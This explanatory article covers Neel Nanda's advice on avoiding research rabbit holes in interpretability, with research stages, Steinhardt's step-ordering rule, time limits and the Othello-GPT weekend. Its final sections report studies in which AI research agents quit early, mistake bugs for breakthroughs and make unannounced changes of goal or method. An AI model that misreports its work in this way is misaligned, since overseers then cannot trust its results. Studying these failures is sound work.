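# Neel Nanda's warning against research rabbit holes in interpretability work

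## What Nanda warns against, and the stages of research he has in mind

Neel Nanda leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind and mentors people who are new to the field. He warns them against rabbit holes, which are lines of work that keep absorbing time after they have stopped yielding useful information. In a September 2025 guide for newcomers, he says that researchers commonly get into one by finding a random anomaly and zooming in on it. He lists this as a mistake, but explains in a footnote that by "mistake" he means something he often sees people do and thinks serves them badly, which leaves room for cases where it was the right choice.

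Nanda told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that mechanistic interpretability means using a model's internals to understand it. These internals are the weights, which are numbers set during training, and the activations, which are numbers the model computes from the weights for each input. A neuron is a single unit in one of the model's layers, and its activation is one number. To study the activations, a researcher can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from them. A researcher can also use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to split the activations into many parts, with only a few active at once, in the hope that each part has a clear meaning. Even the small board-game model that Nanda studied in 2023 has about 16,000 neurons, so a researcher always has more to look at.

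Nanda's advice grew out of supervising beginners. By the summer of 2025 he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. He worked earlier at Anthropic, another AI company, and as an independent researcher, according to his profile on MATS's *AI Interpretability* page. MATS is a training programme in which new AI safety researchers work under mentors, who each run their own "stream".

Applicants to his stream spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. His ideal application teaches him something new. The best 32 or so then enter a paid, five-week online exploration phase. They prepare part-time for three weeks, then work full-time in pairs for two weeks on a sprint, a short project of fixed length. About eight, chosen largely on their sprint work, go on to a twelve-week research phase in Berkeley, where each pair writes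 a paper and meets Nanda for an hour and a half a week. He sees pressing his scholars to pivot away from directions that are not working as one of the most valuable things he does for them.

The format changed little in 2026. According to DMANET's *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (2025), a mailing-list notice, the summer 2026 stream kept the five-week exploration phase, from 2 February to 6 March, and again took about 32 people. The stated aim is more practical than before. MATS's *Summer 2026* page describes Nanda's approach as pragmatic: he asks what stands between the present and where people want to be by the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly human abilities across the board), and chooses research on that basis. MATS as a whole has moved to three fellowships a year. It has scheduled its first autumn cohort for ten weeks from 28 September 2026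 and the next cohort for twelve weeks from 19 January 2027.

### The four stages

Nanda described his view of research in a series of posts that began in April 2025 with *How I Think About My Research Process*. He divides a project into four stages and gives each a north star, the goal a researcher uses to judge the next step.

The first stage is ideation, where the guiding goal is to find a fruitful problem. A beginner can shorten this stage by taking a problem from a mentor or extending an existing paper.

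In exploration, the second stage, the researcher has no firm hypothesis yet and may not know the right questions. One of Nanda's examples is asking what changes inside a language model when its developer fine-tunes it (trains it further) for chat. The guiding goal is to gain information and "surface area", his term for the knowledge and intuition that build up around a problem.

The understanding stage begins when the researcher can write down a specific hypothesis and say what evidence would count for or against it. By then, the vague question about chat models might have narrowed to whether these models store a summary of the user's message at the marker that ends the user's turn. The researcher's goal in this stage is to become convinced that the hypothesis is true or false.

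In the last stage, distillation, the researcher compresses the findings into a few rigorous claims, gathers enough evidence to persuade a sceptical outsider, and writes the work up. Nanda expects people to move back and forth between stages, returning to exploration if a hypothesis turns out to make no sense.

The stages matter for the warning because the same piece of work can be sensible in one and wasteful in another. In the second post of the sequence, *My Research Process*, Nanda approves of a deep dive into a single prompt during exploration. During understanding he wants numbers, or at least randomly sampled cases, because researchers who choose their own examples can easily pick flattering ones. He wants researchers to keep asking whether they are getting enough information per unit time during exploration, and what they are learning and whether it is relevant to the hypothesis during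 understanding.

### Working without a plan

Nanda thinks researchers often spend more than half of a project working out what is going on and what their plan should be, and he tells beginners that this is fine. He isn't asking them to plan every day and never wander. He thinks many beginners stall early because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They think they should have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and feel bad that they have neither.

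Exploration does require the researcher to keep learning. Someone with no plan is exploring well if they plot the data in several ways, read the model's outputs, change the prompt and learn something new each time. Even with a detailed plan, a researcher can be in a rabbit hole if they will learn nothing from the remaining steps.

Nanda does not object to narrow projects either. He complains that people new to the field avoid projects that feel too small, such as explaining a single neuron rigorously, and his own 2023 project relied on the close study of one. Rabbit holes are therefore hard to recognise from outside, because the same work on the same neuron can be useful for one person and a waste of time for another.

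All this involves the explore-exploit trade-off, the choice between looking for something better and getting more out of what one already has. The terms can be confusing because Nanda also calls one stage of research "exploration". A researcher in that stage who keeps returning to one odd neuron is exploiting, in the trade-off's sense. This is worthwhile while there is more to learn from the neuron, but it becomes a rabbit hole if the researcher continues after that.

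In *My Research Process*, Nanda warns that people can err on either side of this trade-off and need different advice. Some get stuck in rabbit holes. Others suffer from analysis paralysis and never begin, because they are waiting for a perfect opportunity that does not exist. People who switch all the time explore nothing properly and learn nothing. Nanda supposes that readers probably know which way they lean, but that may be optimistic. In the same post he observes that having too little scepticism just feels like doing research, and being in a rabbit hole presumably feels much the same. He does recognise the difficulty, since he says that people need regular prompts to stop and ask whether they could be doing something better.

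### How the warning developed

Nanda's warning began as a note on his own habits, not yet as something he pressed on others. In 2023 he studied Othello-GPT, a small model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. As he recounts in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, he did most of the work in a weekend of about 20 hours, as an experiment in fast research. He then published a log of the work, and one of its many lessons was to notice when you are in a rabbit hole or have stopped learning, and move on. He wrote that he had no idea whether beginners should copy his speed, since he knew from experience what he could safely skip, and that he had probably been lucky that the project was so fruitful.

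By April 2025 Nanda was addressing junior researchers in general. His posts on research process tie the warning to the four stages and add the opposite failing, analysis paralysis. Experience does not remove the danger. Nanda writes that exploration should eventually feel like play, with researchers following their curiosity, but he thinks it is worth checking for rabbit holes even then. He says beginners should not worry about reaching that state at first, because it takes intuitions they do not yet have.

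In his September 2025 guide, Nanda turns the warning into instructions. He presents the random anomaly as the typical trap and sets limits, in hours and days, on work that has taught the researcher nothing new. He also warns of the opposite mistake, that a researcher who does many things superficially will find nothing interesting in any of them. He describes a related, field-wide problem he calls fads, which are lines of research that are popular for a year or so, make some progress, run into limits and lose popularity. A newcomer who learns the field from its older papers may start on such a line just as everyone else is leaving it. Nanda counts some of his own earlier work among these fads.

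In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended the warning to cover a group's choice of direction over many months as well as one person's lost afternoon. Nanda's team had spent much of 2024 on SAEs and later judged that its progress had been much slower than it could have been. The team now wants to set a time limit on exploratory work, two weeks in its own case, and then check the work with a proxy task, an objective test that researchers can run today to see whether they are moving toward their north star. In a talk on the same change of course, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says he uses such tasks to learn whether his research has produced any value at all.

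The December post also changes what counts as a rabbit hole. In the 2023 log, the sign of one is that the researcher stops learning. For the team in 2025, learning is not enough, because, as Google DeepMind put it, "being intellectually satisfying isn't the same as being important". A researcher could keep learning about a quirk of a tiny model and still be in a rabbit hole if nothing important depends on that quirk. This standard is stricter, and it is also more debatable, because researchers can usually tell the same day whether they learned anything, but judging whether a fact is important requires a view of what interpretability is for. The team's view is that it should help AGI go well.

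The two standards can also lead to different judgments of the same work. Nanda learned a great deal from the Othello project in a weekend, and in 2023 he recommended clean, artificial problems like it as a way to gain a lot of insight per hour. Two years later, his team held projects on toy models to a higher standard, because the findings may be oddities that do not carry over to the most capable models.

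### Why interpretability researchers are prone to it

Nanda and his team warn in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it is easy to get "nerd-sniped", or unable to leave an intriguing problem alone, by questions that are interesting but unimportant. Nanda's view of how models work inside suggests why there are so many of these questions. He thinks that models have some high-level structure that people can understand and that drives important actions, followed by a very long tail of increasingly niche and irrelevant rules of thumb. If he is right, anyone who looks closely at a model will keep finding strange things, most of which won't lead to anything useful. Nanda counts short feedback loops among the field's great advantages, but they may also make it harder to stop, since there is always a case for making one more plot when it takes only a few minutes.

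Taste in methods is another cause. The team sees a strong bias among interpretability researchers, itself included, toward exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques, and says this bias often leads to poor tactical decisions. The record of simple methods gives this view some support. In his summary of the interview with Nanda, Wiblin notes that probes have beaten fancier techniques, and that SAEs, the field's biggest bet, have not lived up to initial expectations. Nanda finds it a little embarrassing that probes, a technique about a decade old, are among the field's most useful products, for instance as a cheap way to monitor AI systems for users trying to make biological weapons. An elaborate method also has more parts that can break, and a researcher who spends a week repairing it learns little about the model.

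The most damaging cause may be an early belief that turns out to be false. During exploration, people grow attached to one or two ideas and then assume them in each later experiment, which Nanda describes as a rabbit hole built on false premises. He recommends trying to disprove each belief by reflex, soon after forming it, and keeping most of one's confidence on "something I haven't thought of yet". Researchers still need to follow up promising but unproven ideas to design good experiments. It is fine to be wrong for a while but harmful to stay wrong, which excitement makes more likely. Nanda argues that most true results are dull and a fair number of false ones are thrilling, so a thrilling result deserves extra doubt.

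All of these are hardest on beginners, because the skill that would protect them takes a long time to learn. Discoveries also come from anomalies, and there is no rule for deciding in advance which ones to chase. Nanda thinks that judgement depends on research taste, the trained intuition for which problems, anomalies and experiments are worth pursuing. A beginner learns within hours whether a piece of code works, but waits weeks for feedback on a decision to continue or pivot. Novices, he writes, often become convinced of a direction well before they have learned to doubt a bad one. He thinks little is lost if this happens to them once or twice, on projects they can easily abandon.

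## Planning a project so that a bad direction fails early

A mistaken conviction wastes far more time on a long project. In *My Research Process*, Nanda describes weeks or months of effort on a failed direction as one of the largest time sinks possible. He suggests asking before starting how you could find out as fast as possible if the direction is doomed.

In Nanda's approach, a researcher who already has a hypothesis asks what it confidently predicts, and one who is still exploring asks which basic assumption makes the topic interesting. Nanda then looks for the quickest and dirtiest experiments that could prove the prediction or assumption wrong. He would rather run several from different angles than put a lot of effort into one. For example, to test the hypothesis that chat models store a summary of the user's message at the end-of-turn marker, a researcher could spend an afternoon overwriting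 the activations at that marker on a handful of prompts to see whether the replies change. If they never do, the model probably doesn't rely on a summary there.

### Goals, a rough plan and cheap experiments

Nanda writes down goals at three levels. The goal is the north star for the whole project, on a scale of months. A sub-goal is the aim of the current part of the project, over weeks. An objective is a concrete outcome to reach in a few days, or up to about a week. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he gives "make models believe they are not being tested" as an example of a north star. Someone with that goal might spend a few weeks looking for where a model represents the suspicion that it is being tested, and spend the current week training a probe to tell test prompts from ordinary ones. If the probe fails, the researcher has missed that objective but can still keep the sub-goal.

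Nanda also recommends writing a plan, at least for the current stage, with a time estimate for each step. He doesn't expect anyone to stick to it, but writing it makes researchers think the project through, notice uncertainties they could ask someone about, and question whether every part is necessary. He finds plans most important once there is a hypothesis to test or a result to write up, and typically wouldn't spend more than a few hours on one unless a mentor will give good feedback.

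Fast experiments usually come first. Nanda prefers a crude experiment that gives some early evidence to a conclusive one that takes weeks. He tests code on the smallest available model, trains on a small amount of data first, and builds evaluations that let a long training run fail early. In his September 2025 guide, he tells beginners to stop before any experiment of more than 30 minutes, list the alternatives, and ask whether it is the fastest way to gain information. A long experiment makes more sense late in a project, when the researcher knows enough to choose it well. Nanda concedes that people can move too fast and introduce bugs that lose them more time later. He has no formula for balancing speed against care and mostly recommends trying things and seeing how they go.

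### Steinhardt's method and the ordering rule

Nanda refers readers who want more on setting priorities to "Research as a Stochastic Decision Process", an essay by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. MAIA, an AI safety student group at MIT, dates the essay to 2018 and recommends it in its course alongside work by Nanda. Steinhardt writes that he made little progress for over a year before he adopted the essay's method, and then finished a project every four months on average, though he acknowledges that other changes contributed. He expects the method to at least double a reader's productivity. One person's experience is weak evidence for that, but his reasoning for the method doesn't depend on that experience.

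Steinhardt recommends starting with the steps that give the most information per unit time. He used to start with the easiest parts of a project, only to hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to scrap the whole plan. Starting with the hardest part is not quite right either, because "hard" can mean that a step takes a long time or that it is likely to fail. A tricky calculation of a familiar kind may take days but almost certainly work, while a short, unfamiliar step could end the project within hours.

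In a simple version of the problem, every step must succeed, the steps are independent, and the researcher can do them in any order. The researcher learns whether a step has failed only at the end of it, and stops at the first failure. If a step has chance of success p and takes time t, the best order runs from the highest chance of failure per unit of time, (1 − p)/t, to the lowest.

To see why, take two neighbouring steps, A and B. Doing A first costs the time for A, plus the time for B if A succeeds, so the expected time is t₁ + p₁t₂, where 1 stands for A and 2 for B. Doing B first gives t₂ + p₂t₁. Starting with A is therefore quicker when

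t₁ + p₁t₂ < t₂ + p₂t₁,

which rearranges to

(1 − p₁)/t₁ > (1 − p₂)/t₂.

Swapping A and B makes no difference to the steps before them, or to the steps after them, which the researcher reaches only if both A and B succeed. Swapping therefore improves any plan that puts a lower-scoring step directly before a higher-scoring one, and repeated swaps sort the steps from highest score to lowest.

This result is much older than Steinhardt's essay. Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues (2021), in *Time-critical testing and search problems*, credit it to three researchers who found it independently between 1960 and 1969, and use the same kind of swap to prove a more general version. The usual setting is a machine that runs only if all its components work, where an engineer wants to find a fault as cheaply as possible. When only one of the steps has to succeed, the best order runs from the highest p/t to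 the lowest, as Ünlüyurt (2025) explains in *Sequential testing problem*. A researcher with three ways of making the same measurement should start with the one that has the best chance of success per hour.

Steinhardt derives his own version in two ways. The first compares how much time each order is expected to save. In one of his examples, an easy task takes 30 minutes and has a 90% chance of success, while a hard task takes four hours and has a 40% chance. Doing the easy task first saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes in expectation, and doing the hard one first saves 0.6 × 30 = 18, so the easy task should go first. For two tasks, this is equivalent to comparing (1 − p)/t. The swap argument shows that sorting by this ratio is enough for longer lists too, though Steinhardt thought they would require checking every possible order, which quickly becomes unmanageable.

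To get around that difficulty, Steinhardt assumes that a failure has the same chance of appearing in every minute of work. The score then becomes ln(1/p)/t, the rate at which failures appear. This reverses the ranking in his example, with the hard task scoring about 0.0038 per minute and the easy one 0.0035, because if the hard task is going to fail, it will probably do so well before the four hours are up. On average, the hard task takes about 157 minutes to fail or finish. Using that expected time as t in (1 − p)/t gives exactly Steinhardt's rate, so the two formulas differ only in when they assume failures appear. The simpler formula fits a training run that reveals nothing until it ends, while Steinhardt's fits a proof that could fail at any line. He thinks both assumptions are somewhat wrong in practice.

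### A worked example

Consider an invented project with three steps, all of which must succeed.

| Step | Chance of success (p) | Days (t) | (1 − p)/t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the effect exists | 0.4 | 2 | 0.30 |
| Show that the measuring tool works | 0.8 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Build a clean data set | 0.95 | 5 | 0.01 |

In the order of the table, the expected time until the project fails or finishes is 2 + 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 days. In reverse, it is 5 + 0.95 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.8 × 2 = 7.47 days. The reverse order feels natural because it starts with the step most likely to go well. In either order, the project has a 30.4% chance of success, and a success takes eight days. The table's order saves time only when the project fails, which takes 2.3 days on average instead of 7.2.

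Steinhardt expects sorting to improve efficiency by a factor of two or three, and expects more from "de-risking", which means finding a quick way to learn whether a step is feasible before doing it properly. Suppose a half-day check would expose a non-existent effect two times in three and never reject a real one. It would end the project early 40% of the time and save the two-day test, so it is worth doing if it takes less than 0.8 days. At half a day, it cuts the expected time from 4.0 days to 3.7. A small check saves more time when it can stand in for a long step. For instance, before setting up a large data set, Steinhardt would download a few thousand examples and read some of them. He also likes to build a prototype with a "cheating" version of a difficult component, such as one that looks at the test answers. If the system still does badly, there is no point in building the real component.

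### Where the rule breaks down

The probabilities are guesses. Steinhardt says he makes up his own numbers, and he actually sorts steps into rough bands of likelihood. His time estimates are better, with an average error of about 30% when he has been practicing estimation. Moderate errors in the probabilities matter little in the example above. Testing for the effect should come first whenever its chance of success is below 0.6, and if the true figure were 0.7, starting there would waste only a tenth of a day.

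Overconfidence is more dangerous. A researcher who is 99% sure that the effect exists will give that test a score of 0.005 and leave it until last. If the true chance is 0.4, the expected time rises to 6.52 days. The rule is therefore least helpful to the overconfident beginners Nanda worries about. They may do better to ask a sceptical colleague to estimate the probability.

Steps are also rarely independent. Showing that an effect exists requires some way of measuring it, and a faulty tool can hide a real effect. Ünlüyurt reports that the ordering problem becomes NP-complete when the results of the steps depend on one another, or when some steps must come before others in an arbitrary pattern, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. A project with five steps has only 120 possible orders, though, so the harder part for a researcher is working out how one result should change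 the odds of the next. Steinhardt often finds that several parts of an experiment must all be right before he gets any signal. If there are ten ways to do each of three steps, he may have to search 1,000 combinations, compared with 30 options if the steps were independent.

Quick experiments can also give the wrong answer. The simple rule assumes perfect tests. Ünlüyurt notes that when tests are imperfect, a planner must also include a penalty for wrong conclusions or limit how likely they are. Steinhardt points out that a failed experiment may have tried only a tiny fraction of the ways to carry out an idea, so he asks why it failed and wants a solid argument, not just lost enthusiasm after a few attempts, before he rules the idea out. Nanda is readier to leave a direction simply because it has stopped teaching him anything, which frees up time sooner but will sometimes mean abandoning a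 good idea.

During exploration, the researcher cannot list the steps in advance. Nanda observes that at this stage it is hard to tell which experiments will be most useful, but fairly easy to tell which are practical. If every experiment seems equally likely to settle something, the ordering rule reduces to doing the shortest first, which is roughly Nanda's preference for fast experiments. Even this version of the rule treats a failure as the end of the project, but a researcher whose first idea fails may find the reason more interesting than the idea.

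### Advice from other mentors

Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic and mentors junior researchers, builds directly on Steinhardt in *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024). He argues that a few messages to a chatbot can sometimes settle a question that would otherwise need a large training run, and that choosing experiments this carefully can yield ten times as much information per unit time. He recommends trying out an idea in a fixed order and skipping a stage only for a very strong reason. The researcher first sends 10 to 100 messages to various models, then adds worked examples to the prompt, then samples many answers and keeps the best, and then tries fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, is generally a last resort. Picking the best of many samples is also an easy way to preview the results of reinforcement learning, because it shows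 what highly rewarded answers look like and can expose a faulty reward before any training.

Perez excludes interpretability from his advice, and his time limits reflect this. He wants experiments to take no more than about 16 hours, so that a researcher can run one overnight and plan the next in the morning, and he likes to have something running almost constantly during the main phase of a project. Nanda's pause at 30 minutes suits a field where many results arrive in minutes. They agree, however, on starting with simple methods. Nanda often starts by just talking to the model, and in one project he supervised, on apparent self-preservation in advanced models, such methods answered the question without studying the models' internals.

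A commenter on Perez's post doubted that Steinhardt's approach suits deep learning, because it is hard to prove an abstract idea wrong and one failed attempt teaches little about others. The commenter preferred to try many distinct approaches quickly until one gives a deep insight. Perez agreed that speed helps, but replied that language-model researchers should rarely get stuck for long because they have so many easier problems to move on to. Perez's argument for leaving a stuck project is stronger than Steinhardt's, but it holds only while easier problems remain plentiful.

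Early tests may also make up for weak intuition. In *How I select alignment research projects*, an interview with Perez, Henry Sleight asked whether deciding by experiment works only for someone with good instincts about alignment. Perez said he didn't think his own were particularly strong. This is encouraging for beginners, who haven't yet developed research taste, though years of running experiments must have taught Perez a lot about which ones to try.

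Lawrence Chan, another alignment researcher, gave similar advice in December 2022 in "Touch reality as soon as possible". He means getting concrete feedback, from an experiment or occasionally a proof, that could show a belief to be wrong. He describes spending a month on a language model with a tree-shaped structure, mostly fixing details of the code, when small tests might have shown him much sooner that the idea was wrong. In another project, he and his colleagues spent several months trying to use Bayesian neural networks, which are meant to measure how uncertain their predictions are. Nothing came of it. They had never checked the method itself, and a few months later an engineer found that many methods of this type, including theirs, often failed on tiny artificial problems.

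Chan mainly addresses people who think and read for too long before running anything, whereas someone in a rabbit hole may be running experiments all day. His standard also helps the person in the rabbit hole if they apply it to each experiment, because another plot that could not change their mind gives them no new contact with reality. In December 2024, Chan said that his core idea had held up but that he would no longer actively recommend the post, partly because alignment research had become much more experimental.

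Chan recommends toy examples as a quick test, but another researcher, Scott Emmons, objected that improvements on toy problems in deep learning often fail to carry over to real ones, and Chan added this warning to his post. Nanda partly avoids this problem because he uses small models to check that his code works before he turns to the model he wants to understand.

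## Checking during the work whether a thread still teaches anything

Early tests catch only the problems that a researcher thinks of in advance. A thread (one line of experiments within a project) can also start well and later stop producing new insights. Nanda therefore wants researchers to check their threads at fixed times, even when nothing feels wrong.

### The routine

| When | Question | What to do |
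|---|---|---|
| Every hour or two, on a timer | Am I making progress? | If stuck or off track, take five minutes to list what else to do |
| After two hours without learning anything, in a beginner's mini-project of one to five days | What else could I try? | Switch to another approach; after two or three dead ends, feel free to pick another problem |
| After five hours without learning anything, in a fuller project | What else could I try? | Probably switch to another approach |
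| After two days without learning anything | Should I be doing this at all? | Seriously consider a pivot |
| At least once a day | Is this my highest priority? | Change the plan if it isn't |
| At least once a week | What is my goal, and how far have I come? | Hold a longer review |

Nanda doesn't say how he chose these limits, but they roughly suit the projects. Two hours is a quarter of a one-day project, and five hours is about a sixteenth of a two-week sprint. They also allow many attempts. Nanda wants a new plot every few minutes when experiments run quickly, and a researcher who makes one every five minutes will have 60 after five hours. If none of them is informative, the approach is probably wrong.

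Switching approach can be a small step, such as changing the prompt, training a probe or reading examples from the data set. Nanda is also happy for people to stop for half a day to learn missing background, so the limits apply to stalled work, not study.

The word "learning" is a weak point because someone who inspects neurons all day can find a new oddity nearly every hour, count each one as learning, and never reach a limit. The weekly review offers some protection because it starts from the goal. Nanda also uses it to ask himself what took the most time, what got in the way, which mistakes to prevent, what is still confusing and what he might be missing. He suggests writing down why an experiment seems like the right choice and later checking whether it was.

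Between checks, Nanda wants people to carry out the plan without worrying whether it is the best one. He regards choosing and executing as different mental modes and advises against doing both at once. The next step in research is nearly always uncertain, so reopening the choice halfway through each experiment interrupts the work before it has produced any new evidence. But a researcher who never reopens the choice can miss a better idea, which Nanda finds is often easy to think of once something prompts the researcher to look.

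The fixed limits also make up for judgement that a researcher hasn't yet developed. Nanda counts knowing when to pivot among the skills that people learn over weeks, along with choosing the next experiment and spotting a bad idea without trying it. Someone who abandons a project gets at most one piece of feedback on that decision, and may never find out what would have happened if they had continued.

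### The Othello-GPT weekend

Nanda's 2023 log contains examples of these decisions. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained Othello-GPT only on lists of moves from random legal games, yet found that it kept track of the board. A small neural network used as a probe could read the board from the model's activations with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 20.4% for a linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations. This puzzled Nanda, who expected models to store information in a form that linear probes can read. A real exception would have made him notably more pessimistic about mechanistic interpretability.

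Nanda spent about four of his 20 hours on plots, partly because of bugs in an animation that replayed a game move by move. He later thought he could have managed with much less. Pictures of the board were valuable, but fixing a plotting library couldn't teach him anything about the model.

Nanda then looked at the model's attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier moves to the current one. He learned little from them because he didn't know how to think about a sequence of past moves. Some heads attended only to every other move. This was his first clue to the eventual answer, but he didn't recognise it, which shows that a researcher who drops a stalled thread can miss useful evidence.

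Nanda next tried activation patching, in which a researcher runs the model on two nearly identical inputs, copies an activation from the first run into the second, and measures how much of the first run's output this restores. He couldn't think of a principled way to choose the two games, so he changed the last of 30 moves, which made one square an illegal next move. Comparing the two games left him with about ten neurons to understand. They looked so easy to interpret that he drifted into examining neurons in general, with no particular goal, until he lost momentum and went back to patching.

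He now patched neurons one at a time, starting with those whose activations differed most between the games. Copying just neuron 1393 in layer 5 restored 75% of the effect on that square. He put everything else aside to find out why. Part of the answer seemed to involve neurons in the last layer that compensate when other parts of the model fail. He decided this wasn't very interesting and moved on.

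To see what neuron 1393 responded to, Nanda took the 30 positions, out of about 3,000, that activated it most. The colours of the pieces on two neighbouring squares varied, but when he relabelled them by whose turn it was, one square held an opponent's piece and the other held the player's own. A few other neurons also made sense only with the new labels, so he suspected that the model tracks "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

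The hunch would explain why linear probes had failed. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, so an activation pattern that means "mine" stands for black on one move and white on the next. For a linear probe trained to find black pieces across all moves, the signal reverses every turn.

Nanda's instinct was to validate the idea on many more neurons, but he was late for work and decided to train linear probes right away, with separate ones for odd and even moves. He had never trained one before and guessed most of the settings, but the first long training run worked.

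Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg later tested the idea properly in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). On 1,000 new games, a linear probe for "mine" and "yours" reached 99.6% accuracy at its best layer, while one for black and white reached about 75%. They also edited the model's internal board by adding the probe's directions to its activations. Its predicted moves then averaged 0.10 errors per case against the edited board, compared with 2.72 without the edit. The idea doesn't explain everything, since late in a game the model often computes the legal moves before the full board.

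### Why the odd neuron was not a rabbit hole

Nanda succeeded by finding an anomaly and zooming in on it, which is almost word for word the mistake he warns against. One difference is that he found the anomaly by testing how much each neuron affected the output, not at random. A result of 75% for one neuron among about 16,000 needed explaining.

Nanda also wanted to know why neuron 1393 mattered so much, and quick experiments kept changing his answer. During his earlier tangent he had looked at neurons without a goal, so his plots had no question to answer. He left neuron 1393 as soon as he saw signs of something bigger. He never fully explained it, and invited other people to finish the analysis.

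He could not have known from any of this at the start that the neuron would explain why linear probes failed. He discovered that several steps later, and another neuron with an equally large effect might have led only to the compensating neurons in the last layer. Someone in the middle of such a thread can judge whether the effect is large and whether the last hour changed their mind, but has to guess how useful the result will be.

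Nanda attributes the result partly to luck and warns against generalising from one example. Experienced people did have reasons to look for a linear representation, since Chris Olah, another interpretability researcher, had separately predicted that one lay underneath the earlier result. But a beginner might have spent the weekend on the compensating neurons, and people seldom publish logs of unproductive research.

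### The opposite failures

In his account of the weekend, Nanda says he struggled most with perfectionism, and that suppressing it was by far the most important change he made. Elsewhere he says that, as a former pure mathematician, he has found it hard to act without knowing the right answer. This is close to the analysis paralysis he warns others about, and his remedy is to make a best guess and act on it. That is reasonable for a beginner because most of the value of an early project is in what they learn, and they can learn even from a bad decision.

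Switching too often especially harms beginners because they never learn how to get unstuck, a skill Nanda expects to take days of practice. In longer projects, the related danger is dividing one's effort among too many things.

The time limits could make both of these worse. A restless person can treat two slow hours as a reason to drop a thread just before it gets interesting, so Nanda tells readers to follow only the advice that fits their own failing. A research log can help them identify that failing, since ten threads each dropped within an hour suggest a different problem from one thread that has lasted all week.

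### When AI agents run the experiments

AI agents can now run many of these experiments themselves, but they often stop too early. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model usage for each. The agent given a question about the personas of language models planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five, when the first of its three methods gave some basic positive results.

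Both agents dropped their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small, weak tests, and never fundamentally changed direction again. The agents' own automated reviewer kept rejecting the drafts, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They gave up promising threads too soon, then spent too long on a poor one. The papers' original authors rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample. Newer models may do better, though Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol.

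A limit on unproductive hours doesn't help when an agent quits early. *Agon* argues that a failed first experiment is more likely to mean a bug than a bad idea, so the person supervising the agent should ask whether the test could have worked.

Committing to a direction for a minimum period may also help. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, had groups of agents investigate whether a game-playing model makes plans, a question that human researchers had already answered in a paper the agents couldn't see. A supervising agent held each of the others to its chosen direction for a set period. The agents also had to stop and assess their work every 50 rounds in runs of 300. They recovered an average of 75.8% of the earlier paper's findings with both measures and 57.9% without them.

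This resembles Nanda's separation of choosing from executing, and is some evidence that the separation works, at least for agents. Du and Chung removed both measures together, in three runs on one task, so either the commitment or the review alone may have produced the effect. The measures also did not give the agents research taste. One of the original paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals that went beyond its findings, and gave 75% of them only 1 or 2 points out of 5 because they dwelt on minor details. Nanda would recognise these as likely rabbit holes.

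People who use agents must also check whether the agent learned what it says it learned. *You and Your Research Agent*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes agents that mistake bugs for breakthroughs and accept 100% accuracy at face value. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the part of an SAE that best matched a given concept. Claude Opus 5 tested one candidate for Portuguese and chose it even though it responded more strongly to an English sentence (4.50) than to the Portuguese one (3.81). The same model did well on the concept "cat", rejecting a candidate that it found also responded to "copycat" and "catalytic". Across the tasks, good counterexamples and careful reading of the results mattered more than how much the agents searched.

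In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 by agents and ten by people. More than 90% had at least one problem with reproducibility. Human reviewers took 2.2 hours on average to check each piece, which is longer than Nanda lets a beginner go without learning anything. Goodfire points out that agents can also follow several threads at once, so a researcher no longer has to drop one thread to try another. Nanda's limits in hours therefore make more sense as limits on the researcher's reading time than on the agent's running time.

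Bai and colleagues automated some of the reading with an agent that reruns the code and compares it with the original plan, which can reveal a change of goal or an unannounced change of method. The agent caught 67 of the 87 problems that human reviewers found, and 51 that they had missed. It doesn't judge whether the question was worth asking, so the researcher still has to decide whether to continue the thread.

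## Deciding after two weeks whether to continue

Hourly and daily checks cover individual lines of investigation. Nanda also wants researchers to review the whole project on a date they choose before they start, usually after about two weeks. He gives one version of this rule to learners, and his team at Google DeepMind uses another for its exploratory work.

### Sprints for learners, time-boxes for the team

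After a few weeks of mini-projects, a learner moves on to sprints of one to two weeks. After each sprint, the learner does a post-mortem, reviewing what they tried, what worked, what mistakes they made and what they would do differently. Nanda suggests spending at least an hour on this even after a mini-project of a few days. The learner then switches to something else unless the sprint went very well and has momentum.

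Under this rule, a project that went fairly well still ends. Early projects are mostly practice, so stopping is less wasteful than it would be if the learner mainly needed results. Someone who works in two-week sprints for twelve weeks has to decide six times whether to continue, a decision they might never face if they spent all twelve weeks on one project.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how Nanda's team limits exploratory projects. The researchers set a time-box during which they can follow their curiosity without thinking about proxy tasks. Every few days they pause to ask what the big idea is, which threads look most promising and whether they are in a rabbit hole. When the time is up, they look for a proxy task that would confirm what they think they have found, ideally while talking to someone outside the project. If they can't find one after a real effort, they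 either stop or extend the time-box once, with a new limit.

A project that starts from a proxy task gets this kind of feedback from the beginning. Helena Casademunt and Caden Juang, two MATS researchers whom the team supervised, wanted to stop a model from learning a misleading cue present in all of its training data, without changing the data. They tried several methods that failed and changed the data set along the way, but they could always tell whether the model had learned the cue.

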